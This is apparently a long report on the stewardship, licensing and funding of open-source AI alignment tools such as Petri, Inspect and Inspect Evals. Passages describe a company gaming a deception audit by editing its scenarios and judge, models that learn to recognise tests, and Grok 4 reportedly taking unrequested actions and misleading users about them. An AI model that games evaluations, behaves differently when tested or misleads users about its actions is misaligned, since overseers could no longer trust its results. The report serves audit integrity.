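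WordPress's arrangement was a poor one because the same man led a competitor of WP Engine, helped govern the charity that owned the name, and controlled the update service. A dispute about royalties could therefore interrupt updates for website owners who had no part in it. The arrangement would be poor even if the court decides that WP Engine infringed the trademark, and even though owners have a legitimate interest in charging for some uses of a name.

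A person can own a name and still let others use it. Torvalds owns the "Linux" trademark, and the Linux Foundation's *The Linux Mark* describes a programme that gives approved applicants a free, perpetual, worldwide licence to use it in their own trademarks. In return, they agree not to challenge his ownership and to credit it properly.

An AI laboratory could recreate the WordPress problem by giving a tool's name to a nonprofit while keeping an exclusive commercial licence to it. Rival testing firms would then need the laboratory's permission to use the name for their services. The nonprofit should offer commercial licences on equal terms and hold the accounts used to send updates to users.

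### A good score from an edited audit

In a hypothetical example, a foundation owns the name of Lantern, an auditing tool built like Petri. Lantern puts a model through 100 scenarios, and a judge model flags every transcript in which the tested model deceives the user. When a company tests its chatbot with the official version, the judge flags 18 of the 100 transcripts.

The company drops 20 scenarios that it considers unrealistic, which account for 12 of the flags. That leaves 6 flags in 80 scenarios, or 7.5%. The company then tells the judge to count only outright false statements, not misleading omissions, which removes another 4 flags. It advertises the remaining 2 in 80 as a deception rate of 2.5% on Lantern.

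An open licence allows all of these edits, and the company might defend each of them in good faith. If the company released the edited tool as Lantern, the foundation could demand a different name under the rules of Apache, the Linux Foundation or NumFOCUS. The Python Software Foundation's rules for free distributions would at least require a clear notice of the changes.

But the company has released only a number. The foundation could argue that readers will think the official test produced it, and might well succeed. The company would answer that it merely named the tool it had used, as people often do with benchmarks. The *Trademark Usage & Guidelines* of LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's umbrella for blockchain projects, require approval of press releases that use its marks. A similar rule for Lantern would help with companies that ask first, but a company that has signed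 nothing could ignore it and risk a trademark suit.

The law on misleading advertising may fit the complaint better, since the main problem is the 2.5% figure. In the United States, a rival that lost sales because of the claim could sue. If the advertisement said "a modified version of Lantern" in readable type, the foundation would have little to object to, even though many readers would remember only the figure.

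The foundation could also reply in public, but it should choose its words carefully. The judge refused to dismiss a defamation claim by WP Engine over Mullenweg's description of its product as "chopped up, hacked, butchered", according to Bloomberg Law's *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit* (2025). Publishing the 18% result next to a list of the edits would be safer and more useful to readers than calling the company a cheat.

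Version labels make that comparison easier. A full label would give Lantern's version number, the judge model and a fingerprint of the scenarios and instructions, a short code computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters a word. Two laboratories that quote the same label can at least be confident they meant to run the same test. If a company edited the judge's instructions and reported the new fingerprint, readers would know not to compare its score with the official ones. A dishonest company could run the edited files and print the official fingerprint, and someone would have to rerun the audit or inspect the transcripts to catch it.

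A conformance programme adds that check. The foundation registers a second mark, such as "Lantern Verified", and licenses it only to companies that follow published rules. The Linux Foundation already does this. Under its *Trademark Usage* policy, nobody may call a product certified under its marks without passing the required tests and getting explicit permission. Its registered marks include Certified Kubernetes, for versions of Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. The Yocto Project's *Trademark* page describes a similar registration for products compatible with its tools for building custom Linux systems.

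For Lantern, the rules could require the official scenarios and judge, a complete set of transcripts, and registration of each audit before it starts. Without registration, a company could run the unmodified test 20 times and publish the best result under an accurate name and version label. The foundation could withhold the badge from the 2.5% score, but it couldn't stop the company from advertising the score without one. The missing badge would hurt the company only if customers and regulators had learned to look for it.

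A vendor that changes its product until it passes the Kubernetes compatibility test has made the product more compatible, which is the purpose of the test, but an AI company that trains its model on Lantern's public scenarios until the flags disappear may only have taught the model to recognise Lantern. The foundation could certify that the company ran the official test properly and reported every result, but the badge should not describe the model as safe.

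## What the pooled money pays for

A foundation that owns a tool's name needs someone to answer trademark queries, run the servers and renew the insurance. Donors pay for this, and most of the money comes from companies. The share of a donation that reaches the software's developers depends on the foundation and on how the donor gives.

### Four routes from donor to project

*General sponsorship* goes into one fund for the whole foundation. On the Apache Software Foundation's price list, a Bronze sponsor pays $6,000 a year and gets its name on a thanks page, a badge for its own website and a listing in Apache's reports. Silver sponsors also get their logo on the page and a mention in every press release. Apache says no more than a quarter of a sponsorship may be services instead of cash. It also holds calls with its Gold and Platinum sponsors, according to its *Board of Directors Meeting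 Minutes April 15, 2026* (2026), so the largest donors can share their views, but they have no vote.

Membership dues are the Linux Foundation's main source of income, and they can buy a vote on how the money is spent. A Platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, pays into a budget and sits on the board that spends it. If an interpretability library belonged to a fund like this, its maintainers could ask the board for a release engineer, but the board could refuse. A project whose supporters pay no dues would probably get legal help and servers but very little cash.

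*Restricted funds* are the usual way to support a project at NumFOCUS. A funder makes a grant for one project, NumFOCUS takes its fee, and the project spends the rest within the terms of the grant. Apache has a narrower version called targeted sponsorship.

*Events* raise money for some foundations and cost others money. Apache took in $219,052 from conference sponsors and registrations in fiscal 2026, which ended in April, and spent $284,333 on conferences, plus $53,910 on helping people travel to them. The Linux Foundation forecast $58.6 million in event income for 2025. Its accounts list $16.8 million for event services, but the difference isn't necessarily profit, because projects may pay for their own conferences from other budget lines.

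| Body | Who may spend the money | Does it pay programmers? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | The foundation's officers, within a budget that the board approves | Yes for the foundation's own systems, no for project code |
| Linux Foundation | The boards of funded projects, and central management for shared services | Some, including Linus Torvalds |
| NumFOCUS | Each project for its own fund, the common board for the rest | Yes, from a project's grants |
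| Python Software Foundation | The foundation's staff, under its board | Yes, for the language and its package index |

### Apache's rule on paying for code

In *The ASF @ 15*, its fifteenth-anniversary post, the Apache Software Foundation states that it "does not pay for software development within its projects" and does not influence their technical direction. The two policies are connected because if the foundation paid two committers out of ten, it would be choosing whose work mattered, and the other eight might reasonably wonder why they were volunteering. Many committers have employers who pay them to work on Apache projects, so the rule leaves that choice to companies.

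The Apache Software Foundation's *Targeted Sponsorship Policy* gives donors a limited way to support a particular project. It sorts possible gifts into three groups. Apache can approve gifts such as cloud credits and a project hackathon. Documentation and payments to release managers "have merit to be discussed further". Approval is "highly unlikely" for code development or a donate button on a project's page.

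If a company gives $100,000 to an interpretability library hosted at Apache, at least $15,000 goes to the foundation's general services. The rest could pay for computing time or a hackathon, and perhaps a technical writer. It could not pay the maintainer to add support for new model families, the work such a library needs most. The project has 12 months to use the money. After that, Apache may move what is left to its general fund. The donor gets no refund if the project retires or leaves Apache.

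In spring 2026, the committee behind Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of Java programs, asked to spend targeted money on sorting security reports, managing releases and writing documentation. Committee members would be paid to do the work. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes May 20, 2026* (2026), the foundation's fundraising officer asked the board whether this counted as paying for development and how to keep the payments within the charity rules on private benefit. The minutes record no decision.

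Apache employs people to write software for its own use. Its Tooling Initiative is building a platform that checks and publishes project releases. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Initiatives* page puts the cost at $500,000 a year and shows that a third of the three-year goal has been raised. Alpha-Omega, a funder of open-source security associated with the Linux Foundation, provided the first money. On the same page, Apache asks every targeted sponsor for a three-year commitment, which is compatible with the 12-month limit only if the sponsor pays in yearly instalments.

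A project with paid developers can still join Apache, as long as someone other than Apache pays them. Meridian Labs could in principle keep paying Petri's developers while Apache held the name.

### Budgets of very different sizes

| | Apache, fiscal 2026 | Linux Foundation, 2025 forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $3.87 million | $311.3 million |
| of which sponsors, members and donors | $3.65 million | $133.3 million |
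| of which events | $0.22 million | $58.6 million |
| Spending | $2.51 million | $284.8 million |
| Projects | 302 | nearly 1,500 |
| Spending per project | about $8,300 | about $190,000 |

The Linux Foundation also forecast $83.6 million from services to projects and $29.6 million from training and certification. Apache's accounts show no comparable income. The Linux Foundation's total spending is more than a hundred times Apache's.

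The averages in the last row are a poor guide to what a new project would get. The Agentic AI Foundation's member dues, for instance, go into its own budget, and a small evaluation framework elsewhere in the Linux Foundation can't draw on them. Apache's average is closer to what a typical project gets, since most of the money pays for services that all projects share. But a project with thousands of automated builds uses far more of those services than one that publishes a release every two years.

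Project support accounts for $181.9 million, or 64%, of the Linux Foundation's forecast spending. The published accounts don't divide this between programmers, event staff, marketing and administration, so the amount spent on writing code is unknown. The Linux kernel gets $8.4 million, about 3%, but this excludes the salaries of most kernel developers, who are employed by companies. Companies also employ most of the people who write many Apache projects. Differences between foundations' budgets therefore mostly reflect how much of the work each foundation pays for itself.

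The Apache Software Foundation's largest expense is staff, at $1.58 million, or 63% of spending. A year earlier, it had no separate line for staff and recorded $1.46 million under infrastructure. Infrastructure then fell to $109,000, so the foundation evidently moved salaries out of that line and into the new one. Together, the two lines total $1.69 million, about 15% more than the year before.

In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation put its annual budget at about $5 million, roughly twice what Apache spends, to support one language and its package index. Much of the difference comes from paying people, including "developers in residence", who review other people's changes, clear old bug reports and work on security. Donors prefer to fund new features, and volunteers tend to put this work off. This arrangement could be a better model than Apache's for an alignment tool that needs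 a paid maintainer.

### Apache's accounts without Anthropic's gift

Apache's public donations rose from about $112,000 in fiscal 2025 to $1.75 million in fiscal 2026. Its operating result went from a deficit of $198,000 to a surplus of $1.36 million. Most of that improvement came from a $1.5 million donation by Anthropic, which made up 39% of the year's revenue.

Apache's treasurer invoiced Anthropic for the gift in March and recorded the whole amount that month as a one-time contribution. The payment arrived in April, the last month of Apache's fiscal year, and Apache announced the gift the same month. Without the gift, Apache would have had an operating deficit of $135,585 for that year.

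Alpha-Omega's $250,000, which Apache announced the same week, is harder to find. If the donations line included both gifts in full, all other donors would have given only $4,575 that year, but Apache received $6,272 in online donations in March and April alone. Some of the money must therefore be in another line, perhaps sponsorship, or outside that year's revenue. If Apache counted all of Alpha-Omega's gift as revenue that year, the deficit without either gift would be $385,585. The underlying deficit was therefore between $136,000 and $386,000, compared with $198,000 the year before.

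Apache can afford deficits of this size for a while. It ended the year with net assets of $5.03 million, and would have had about $3.5 million without Anthropic's money. The fiscal 2027 budget is more worrying, because the board approved spending of $3.41 million against income of $2.64 million, a gap of $766,300. Staff spending rises to $1.97 million. According to the foundation's April minutes, the budget leaves out the new AI money, and additional funding already agreed will cover the gap, since most of the expense is staff.

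If Anthropic's gift is filling the gap, it would last just under two years at that rate. After that, somebody would have to replace the money or cut the jobs. A one-time gift is well suited to one-time work, such as moving old systems to new servers. Using it for permanent staff is riskier because another donor may not come forward.

Losing $1.5 million would have little effect on the Linux Foundation, since that is about half a percent of its forecast revenue. This makes the foundation less dependent on any single company, although a small fund within it can still depend heavily on two or three members.

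Anthropic's donation made up more than a third of the Apache Software Foundation's income in one year, but this matters little for most Apache software, because nobody suspects that a web server is biased towards an AI company. It would matter more for an alignment tool, because the tool's host would be relying on money from a company whose models the tool tests. A rival laboratory whose model scored badly would probably cite the donation to question the result, even though the project's committers would still control the scoring.

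### The Responsible AI Initiative

On 7 April 2026 the Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced Anthropic's gift as support for its infrastructure, security and community. The announcement said the gift would help pay for build systems and project services, among other costs, and did not mention an AI programme. The next day the Apache Software Foundation (2026) launched the Responsible AI Initiative, with a goal of $10 million and a minimum term of three years. Anthropic's $1.5 million and Alpha-Omega's $250,000 became its seed money.

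FOSS Force, a site that covers open-source software, responded to the first announcement with *Does Acting Like Good Guys Actually Make Anthropic Good Guys?*, published at about the time of the second announcement. The article pointed out that most gifts to Apache go into a general fund, whereas donors to the Linux Foundation often choose a project. It also asked whether Anthropic was repaying a debt to open source or buying goodwill. The site's next article, *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative*, complained that an infrastructure grant had "quietly" become something else.

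The criticism is partly fair because the two announcements overlap, as the initiative does pay for security and shared tools. But a general gift helps a 20-year-old web framework as much as a machine-learning library, whereas the initiative favours projects that AI developers use. Apache's president told the board that the initiative and the donations had been put together very quickly, so the confusion more likely came from haste than concealment.

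Apache also had not settled how to account for the gift. It called the initiative a targeted sponsorship effort, and it normally tracks targeted money separately. But in April the treasurer asked the board whether it wanted to track spending against Anthropic's contribution, and he was still asking in May. Until the board decides, outsiders cannot check which description of the gift was accurate.

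The initiative gives Apache projects and the foundation's own teams access to AI models, including for security work. It also supports projects that AI developers build on, such as data pipelines, storage and search, and pays for conference sessions, hackathons and possibly scholarships. Alongside the initiative, Apache mentions its guidelines that projects using AI should maintain human oversight and security and respect licences.

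None of this is alignment research. The initiative might help secure the software that moves data into a training run, but it has no programme for testing whether the trained model deceives people. An evaluation tool hosted at Apache might still benefit from the access to models, because running thousands of test conversations costs money. Its maintainers would have to make sure a company couldn't withdraw the access after a bad score.

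Apache took some months to decide who would run the initiative. In June the board postponed a proposal for a 16-member committee that would give projects access to models and tools (Apache Software Foundation, *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes June 17, 2026*, 2026). On 22 July it instead appointed one officer, Jeff Genender. He is responsible mainly for policies on how the foundation itself uses AI, and for coordinating its models and agents (Apache Software Foundation, *Establish the Office of Vice President, Responsible AI*, 2026).

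### The grant that Python declined

Public money can also come with terms that a foundation won't accept. In January 2025 the Python Software Foundation applied to the US National Science Foundation for $1.5 million over two years to build tools that would automatically screen every package for malware when it was uploaded to the Python Package Index. At the time, its staff mostly dealt with malicious packages after someone had reported them.

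The National Science Foundation recommended the Python Software Foundation's (PSF) proposal for funding, but the PSF withdrew it. The PSF explained in October 2025 that it would have had to affirm that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law, and would run none during the grant. The condition covered everything the PSF did, including work the grant didn't pay for. If the government later found a breach, it could demand back money the PSF had already spent.

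The foundation's board voted unanimously to withdraw, giving up what would have been the largest grant in its history. Its mission includes supporting a diverse community of Python programmers, and although one could read the condition as forbidding only what was already illegal, the foundation had little way of knowing how officials would interpret it a year later. Having to repay $1.5 million could have ruined an organization with a budget of about $5 million.

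In January 2026 the foundation announced that Anthropic would give it $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security. The declined grant was for the same amount and period, and the plans again included automatic screening of new packages. The gift also supports the foundation's general work, including its developers in residence and the package index.

So the work found a funder, but the foundation now depended on a company when it might have depended on a government. This is probably better for Python, because Anthropic needs a safe package index as much as everyone else who uses the language. Inspect and Inspect Evals would benefit too, since researchers install both from that index. Relying on an AI company would be harder for a body that evaluates AI models. A government grant is one of the few large sources of money for such a body outside the industry it examines, so its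 managers would have a stronger reason to accept the grant's difficult terms.

The declined grant also shows that if one project under Model A sponsorship accepts a grant whose terms bind the whole organisation, every other project must follow those terms, even if its members never saw the application. This is another good reason for a sponsor to insist on signing every grant agreement itself.

### The growing cost of security reports

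Apache's security team received more than 41,000 emails in fiscal 2026. After removing spam and grouping replies, it was left with 2,788 threads, 176% more than the year before. Of these, 1,862 reported possible vulnerabilities in 166 of Apache's top-level projects. The rest included requests for support and emails from people confused about the Apache License.

AI appears to explain much of the recent growth in security reports. Since January 2026, the team has received many reports from people who used AI to find the issue or write the report. The Apache Software Foundation's June minutes list 98 security reports in December 2025, 160 in January, 200 in February, 386 in March, 515 in April and 739 in May. Open issues rose from 440 to 1,139 in the three months to 1 June.

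Some of the reports are valuable. Researchers used AI to find a flaw in ActiveMQ, Apache's messaging software, and the US government later added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. But the team also gets large batches of reports from newcomers, and most of these reports look invalid. It now asks newcomers who send such batches to choose a few of their most serious and convincing reports, and checks those before deciding how to treat the rest. In May it was holding back 33 reports this way. It has also left a bug-bounty programme run by an outside company, hired a part-time contractor and begun setting up AI agents to help with the initial sorting.

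Hardly any of this work appears in the accounts. The line for the security team was only $1,268 in fiscal 2026, because its administrator's pay is presumably counted under staffing and the volunteers are unpaid. If a first look at each report takes half an hour, December's 98 reports would take 49 hours, about a third of one person's working month. May's 739 would take about 370 hours, more than two people's full-time work for the month, not counting time spent fixing faults.

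The central team can sort the reports, but each project's own developers have to confirm the flaws and repair them. Volunteers who enjoy writing a logging library didn't sign up to read 20 machine-written bug reports a month, so the Log4j committee's question about paying its members is more urgent than it would have been a few years ago.

Alignment tools can have many kinds of flaws that call for such reports. An evaluation framework may store the keys to a laboratory's model accounts, and it often runs code that an AI agent has just written. If the barrier between that code and the researcher's computer has a flaw, somebody needs to find out quickly. At the same half-hour each, 20 reports a month would take ten hours, which two part-time maintainers would have to take from other work. A host with its own security staff could do the first reading, and for a small project that may be worth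 more than the modest sum it would otherwise get from the common fund.

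## Who looks after alignment software now

Most alignment tools are outside the large software foundations. A government institute, some young nonprofits and a few university groups look after the best-known ones, and a small number of people work across several of them. Petri is the most instructive case because its original owner gave it away for the sake of neutrality.

### Petri at Anthropic

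Petri came out of two programmes that train researchers, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The October 2025 launch announcement, *Petri*, describes a first trial on 14 frontier models with 111 "seed instructions". Each seed briefly describes a situation to create. One describes a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. The auditor model invents the user from that description, writes the background instructions for the model under test and carries on the conversation. If the tested model resists, the auditor can go back a few turns and try another approach.

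Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Anthropic ran all 181 on each tested model twice, once with a Claude model as auditor and once with GPT-5.1, which gave 362 conversations per model. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each scored every conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misleading users about them.

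Using judge models from three companies reduces the risk that Claude scores itself too leniently, but Anthropic also chose the seed scenarios. It concedes that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary because they depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour. The choice of seeds can also affect the ranking. If half the new seeds had given the model access to a company's email, a model that misbehaves mainly with email would have dropped several places, even with the same scoring. xAI could reasonably object to a rival choosing the seeds, even if every seed was fair.

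Petri also needs research as well as bug fixes, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the older seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible message. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the temptations were also harder to notice in the more realistic scenarios, and some models seem to have missed them. Whoever maintains Petri therefore has to work out whether a model scored better because it behaved better or because it didn't notice the temptation, and a host that supplied only bookkeeping and a bank account would be little help with this.

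### What Meridian Labs received

In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic compared the handover to its donation of the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation. The comparison only partly fits, because the Linux Foundation publishes who funds the body that now hosts the protocol and how many votes those funders get.

The code moved from its old repository to Meridian's GitHub account. Users now install it as the inspect-petri package. The package page for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* shows that an automated process in Meridian's repository publishes the releases, so they don't depend on one developer's computer. Meridian keeps version 2 on a separate branch for researchers who need to repeat older audits. It also distributes Bloom, another Anthropic tool. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes Bloom as a way to generate a set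 of scenarios from a description of one behaviour, such as self-preservation.

The new name, Inspect Petri, reflects that the tool depends on the Inspect framework. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention trademark rights or copyright. Anthropic presumably still owns the copyright in the code its staff wrote, but this matters little under an open licence. Who owns the name matters more, for the reasons illustrated by the Lantern example, and transferring a tool's development doesn't by itself transfer its name.

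*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation, describes the tool as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, a government group that attacks models to find their weaknesses.

Some of the work since the move has made Petri run better on other companies' models. According to its changelog, Meridian Labs fixed a message format that Google's Gemini requires. It also simplified the auditor's descriptions of invented tools, because Gemini and Grok had rejected the old ones. These repairs matter whoever owns Petri, because an auditing tool that often crashes on rivals' models can't compare models fairly.

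Another change shows how much judgement routine maintenance requires. Petri used to crash when a judge model refused to score a transcript. It now keeps the transcript and records a blank score. Judges are probably most likely to refuse when a transcript contains something very harmful, so an average that ignores the blanks could make a badly behaved model look better. A maintainer has to decide how to report the blanks, and a company whose model is being compared would have an interest in that decision.

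After the handover, the documentation's sample command still uses one Claude model as auditor and another as judge, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the model under test. Users can name any models, but many will copy the command as it stands. Meridian could switch the example to a panel of judges from several companies, as Anthropic used for version 2.0, but each extra judge would make an audit more expensive. A full audit with one judge already takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount of money.

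Meridian also warns users that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. A provider can therefore cut off researchers who are testing its models, perhaps by accident, since an audit looks much like abuse to the provider. A steward able to sign contracts could negotiate access for legitimate auditors, which a lone researcher can't do.

### What outsiders can check about Meridian

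The biographical article *Joseph J. Allaire* identifies the organisation as Meridian Research Labs, a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that Allaire co-founded in 2025. Allaire is a software engineer who founded RStudio, a company that makes tools for statisticians. He joined the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 and led the development of Inspect there. He is also a visiting researcher at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's US government counterpart.

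Charitable status provides some protection. If Meridian closed, its assets would have to go to another charitable or public purpose, so Anthropic could not simply take Petri back. American charities must also let the public see their annual tax returns, which list directors and total income. But public charities may keep their donors' names private, and tax returns don't show who may merge changes to the judge's instructions.

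Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Petri's documentation names Meridian's board or funders, or explains how Meridian makes decisions. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic no longer publishes Petri's releases, but these sources don't show whether one donor pays for most of the work or whether a company could get a seed removed by complaining to someone at Meridian. Apache got more than a third of its income in one year from Anthropic, which the public knows because Apache published it. A similar donation to Meridian might be harmless, but a company unhappy with its score would want to know about it.

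The transfer was still genuine. Anthropic gave up day-to-day control of a tool it uses on every new Claude model, and Meridian is run by someone with long experience of open-source software. But Petri's neutrality currently depends more on people's confidence in Meridian's staff than on rules that would also bind their successors.

### Inspect has a government owner and a wider team

Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that Meridian hosts it. But as of 26 September 2026, the package records still listed the UK AI Security Institute as Inspect's author, and the code was in a British government repository. The institute also runs the documentation website.

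Meridian's link to Inspect is mainly through Allaire, whom UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes as the creator of Inspect and a founder at Meridian Labs. Meridian also makes several companion tools for Inspect. In its list of extensions, UK AISI credits Meridian with Inspect Flow, which manages large batches of evaluations, and an add-on for a popular code editor. UK AISI and Meridian jointly built Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says its staff helped shape Scout's features.

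A government department owns the framework, while its creator and much of the software around it are at Meridian, an American charity. This works well as long as the two agree. If they disagreed, the institute would have the repository, but the person who knows the code best would be at Meridian.

Inspect is actively maintained. It had ten releases in the first 26 days of September 2026, sometimes two on the same day. More than 240 people have contributed to it, up from about 50 in late 2024. Apache's practice of collecting three votes for every release would be very hard to follow at this pace.

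Other evaluators increasingly rely on Inspect. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo also recalls how painful it was to convert its tests into each partner's framework, and hopes that everyone will settle on Inspect for sharing them. Petri also runs on Inspect, and Bloom runs on Petri. One well-maintained framework is probably better than five neglected ones, but a fault in Inspect can affect METR, Apollo and two governments at once.

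The Python Package Index (PyPI) lists 15 projects under Allaire's personal account, including Inspect, Inspect Evals, Scout, Petri and Bloom. Three different organisations look after these packages. The profile doesn't show who else has access, so others may well be able to publish them too. But an attacker who took over Allaire's account might be able to send malicious code to laboratories and government testers who trust these packages. Shared organisation accounts with several administrators would reduce this risk and the disruption if he left, and would take perhaps a day to set up.

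A government is an unusual steward. It has no model to sell and can't go bankrupt, but ministers can cut an institute's budget or change its purpose. If that happened, Meridian would be the obvious organisation to continue Inspect under a fork. The institute has also made a successor's job easier by publishing its *Engineering Playbook*, which covers the infrastructure around Inspect, including how to isolate untrusted code, control calls to model providers, and host large models. Teams usually build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it.

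### Inspect Evals runs short of money

A different group runs Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests. Its technical lead, Jay Bailey, explained this on a forum to readers who had confused the two, and acknowledged that the structure is "pretty confusing". The institute launched the collection in November 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and from January 2025 it paid Arcadia to manage the collection under a series of contracts.

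In its autumn 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, Arcadia described in unusual detail what this work costs. The collection had grown to more than 90 evaluations and was gaining users and contributors when Arcadia asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff instead of 1.5. But the institute was short of money, and the contract now had to include 20% value-added tax, which came out of the project's budget. Arcadia got £53,000 for September to November, enough for 1.2 staff.

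Tax law caused part of this cut. Britain usually charges value-added tax on payments for a service but not on grants. If the institute had been able to fund the project with a grant, more of the money might have reached the engineers.

Arcadia had promised contributors a first response to a proposed change within three days and follow-ups within 24 hours. It calculated from past records that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time, presumably per week, to meet these targets four times out of five, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It also had to keep some of that time free for important users, who occasionally needed an answer within a day.

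The users included the British institute, CAISI and METR, and some of them ran these evaluations on new models before release. They reported four kinds of trouble:

- They did not fully trust the tests, so each organisation checked them again for itself.
- Small changes to a scorer often meant editing the source code.
- Updates to other software broke tests, or altered results without anyone noticing.
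- Large runs across hundreds of machines were hard to manage.

The people who wrote the tests had usually done so for a research paper and had little reason to fix these problems afterwards. Arcadia's engineers could have fixed them, but on the reduced budget they would barely keep up with incoming changes and bugs.

Arcadia asked for $50,000 to get through the three months. On Manifund, "regrantors" decide which projects receive money that donors have entrusted to them. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, put in $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should support the project with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, provided the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take it on. He also said that evaluations weren't his field and that he was relying partly on the endorsements from users.

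With the grant, the project had £90,000 for the three months, enough for about three staff. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000, or nearly $490,000 at the exchange rate in the proposal, so Hobbhahn's lower figure was about right. That annual cost is about 60 times what Apache spends on an average project and two and a half times the Linux Foundation's average. Apache's model works because companies pay many of its committers. Hardly any company employs people to repair other people's safety tests, so the steward of a collection like this has to pay them itself.

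Two governments relied on the collection to test frontier models, and the one paying for it cut its staff while the work was increasing. Individual grantmakers were able to fill the gap within weeks, partly because the sum was small, but they had no way to commit to the next three years.

### From a collection to a register

The bridge grant gave Arcadia time to look for other funders, and the project was restructured. Generality Labs now maintains Inspect Evals and has since changed the project's commitments.

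By 2026 the Inspect Evals package had more than 200 evaluations. The project's *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable", and that the project would stop accepting code for new evaluations from 8 May 2026. Contributors can instead submit a short file that points to an evaluation in their own repository. Several large software projects had made the same change when their collections became too large for their maintainers.

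The new arrangement saves reviewers time, because a short file takes minutes to review, while a complicated evaluation can take days. But Arcadia had argued in its proposal that without a central collection, people would have to use unmaintained research code from individual repositories. The register partly brings that problem back for new evaluations.

Suppose a doctoral student writes and registers a test for sycophancy, then leaves for a job in industry. Two years later, an update to Inspect breaks the test. Generality Labs can remove the entry or add a warning, but it has no right to merge a repair into the student's repository. Someone would have to copy the code, fix it and register the copy, and papers would then cite two versions of the same test. The register could lessen the damage by keeping a copy of each entry and recording the exact Inspect version it worked with, much as Apache's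 Attic preserves old projects without repairing them.

The older evaluations are better off because Generality Labs still maintains them itself and no longer has to divide its attention among a growing number of new ones. Given the money available in 2025, promising less was more honest than accepting every test and letting the queue grow without saying so.

### Interpretability libraries and an older test framework

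Libraries for examining a model's internals are maintained even less formally. Anthony Duong, for example, helps to maintain SAELens, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features that people can try to interpret. He also maintains two related tools, and small grants paid for a period of work on Inspect. His proposal, *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, asked for as much as possible of the roughly $15,000 a month that he could earn in industry. He planned for two months and worked for seven. This benefited Inspect's users, but a project can't rely on people stretching their grants that far.

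SAELens, TransformerLens, nnsight and EleutherAI's evaluation harness are widely used tools with different institutional homes. nnsight lets researchers read and change activations in models too large for their own computers by running the experiment on shared machines. EleutherAI's harness, which predates Inspect, runs standard benchmarks on language models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used it for a well-known public leaderboard.

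| Tool | Home | Support | Who maintains it | If the home closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | A GitHub organisation of its own | Grants and contributors' time | One primary maintainer, with help from contributors | It has no real host to lose, and depends on its maintainer |
| SAELens | Decode Research, which is behind the Neuronpedia website | Grants | A small group that includes Duong | The library would still run, but connections to the website could break |
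| nnsight | A Northeastern University project, the National Deep Inference Fabric | Mainly the US National Science Foundation | University staff and students | It would still work on a researcher's own computer, without the shared machines |
| Evaluation harness | EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group | Donations, grants and volunteers | EleutherAI's staff and outside contributors | Companies that use it would have good reason to continue a fork |

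TransformerLens is probably the most fragile of the four, although the table makes it look safest because it has no parent organisation that could close. A GitHub organisation can hold the code and let several people manage it, but it can't employ anyone or receive a grant.

The nnsight project has the most substantial backing, because a university can employ engineers and sign for a large public grant. When the grant ends, the project will have difficulty keeping its shared machines running, because machines with enough memory for a large model cost more than volunteers could cover. Public grants in the United States can also carry terms like those that led the Python Software Foundation to withdraw from its grant from the agency that funds nnsight.

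EleutherAI's harness would probably survive the loss of its host. Many companies use it to report results on their own models, so someone would have the motive and staff to maintain it. But the most likely new maintainer would be a company that publishes scores from it, which might make the harness less neutral.

### Fiscal sponsors for AI safety

Ashgro and Anti Entropy specialise in supporting AI safety and related projects. Ashgro acts as a fiscal sponsor, and Anti Entropy has both sponsored projects and helped young organisations with things like hiring and compliance.

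They have an advantage over a general-purpose sponsor because their staff already know the main funders in the field and don't need to be persuaded that testing models for deception serves the public. Maintainers of TransformerLens or a similar library could use one of them to hold a grant and pay a developer. That may be the most practical option while NumFOCUS is closed to new projects.

Such a sponsor doesn't review code, though, and wouldn't normally notice that a library had stopped supporting new models. It passes on grants that a project has won, but has no pooled fund to keep a tool running after the grant ends. A fiscal sponsor would not have closed the gap at Inspect Evals, because Arcadia already had a legal home and an accountant but no customer paying for the other 1.8 staff.

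### ROOST as a model from online safety

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is closer to a full steward, but for a related field. Technology companies and philanthropies launched it in 2025 to build and maintain free software for keeping online platforms safe, such as tools that help moderators find abusive content. Its projects include Osprey, a system that began at the chat company Discord and automatically applies a platform's rules to user activity.

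ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists a president and four other staff, including a chief technology officer, a head of product and an open-source community manager. Alignment tools rarely have a community manager. Someone in that job helps newcomers make a first contribution, and some of those newcomers may become the next maintainers.

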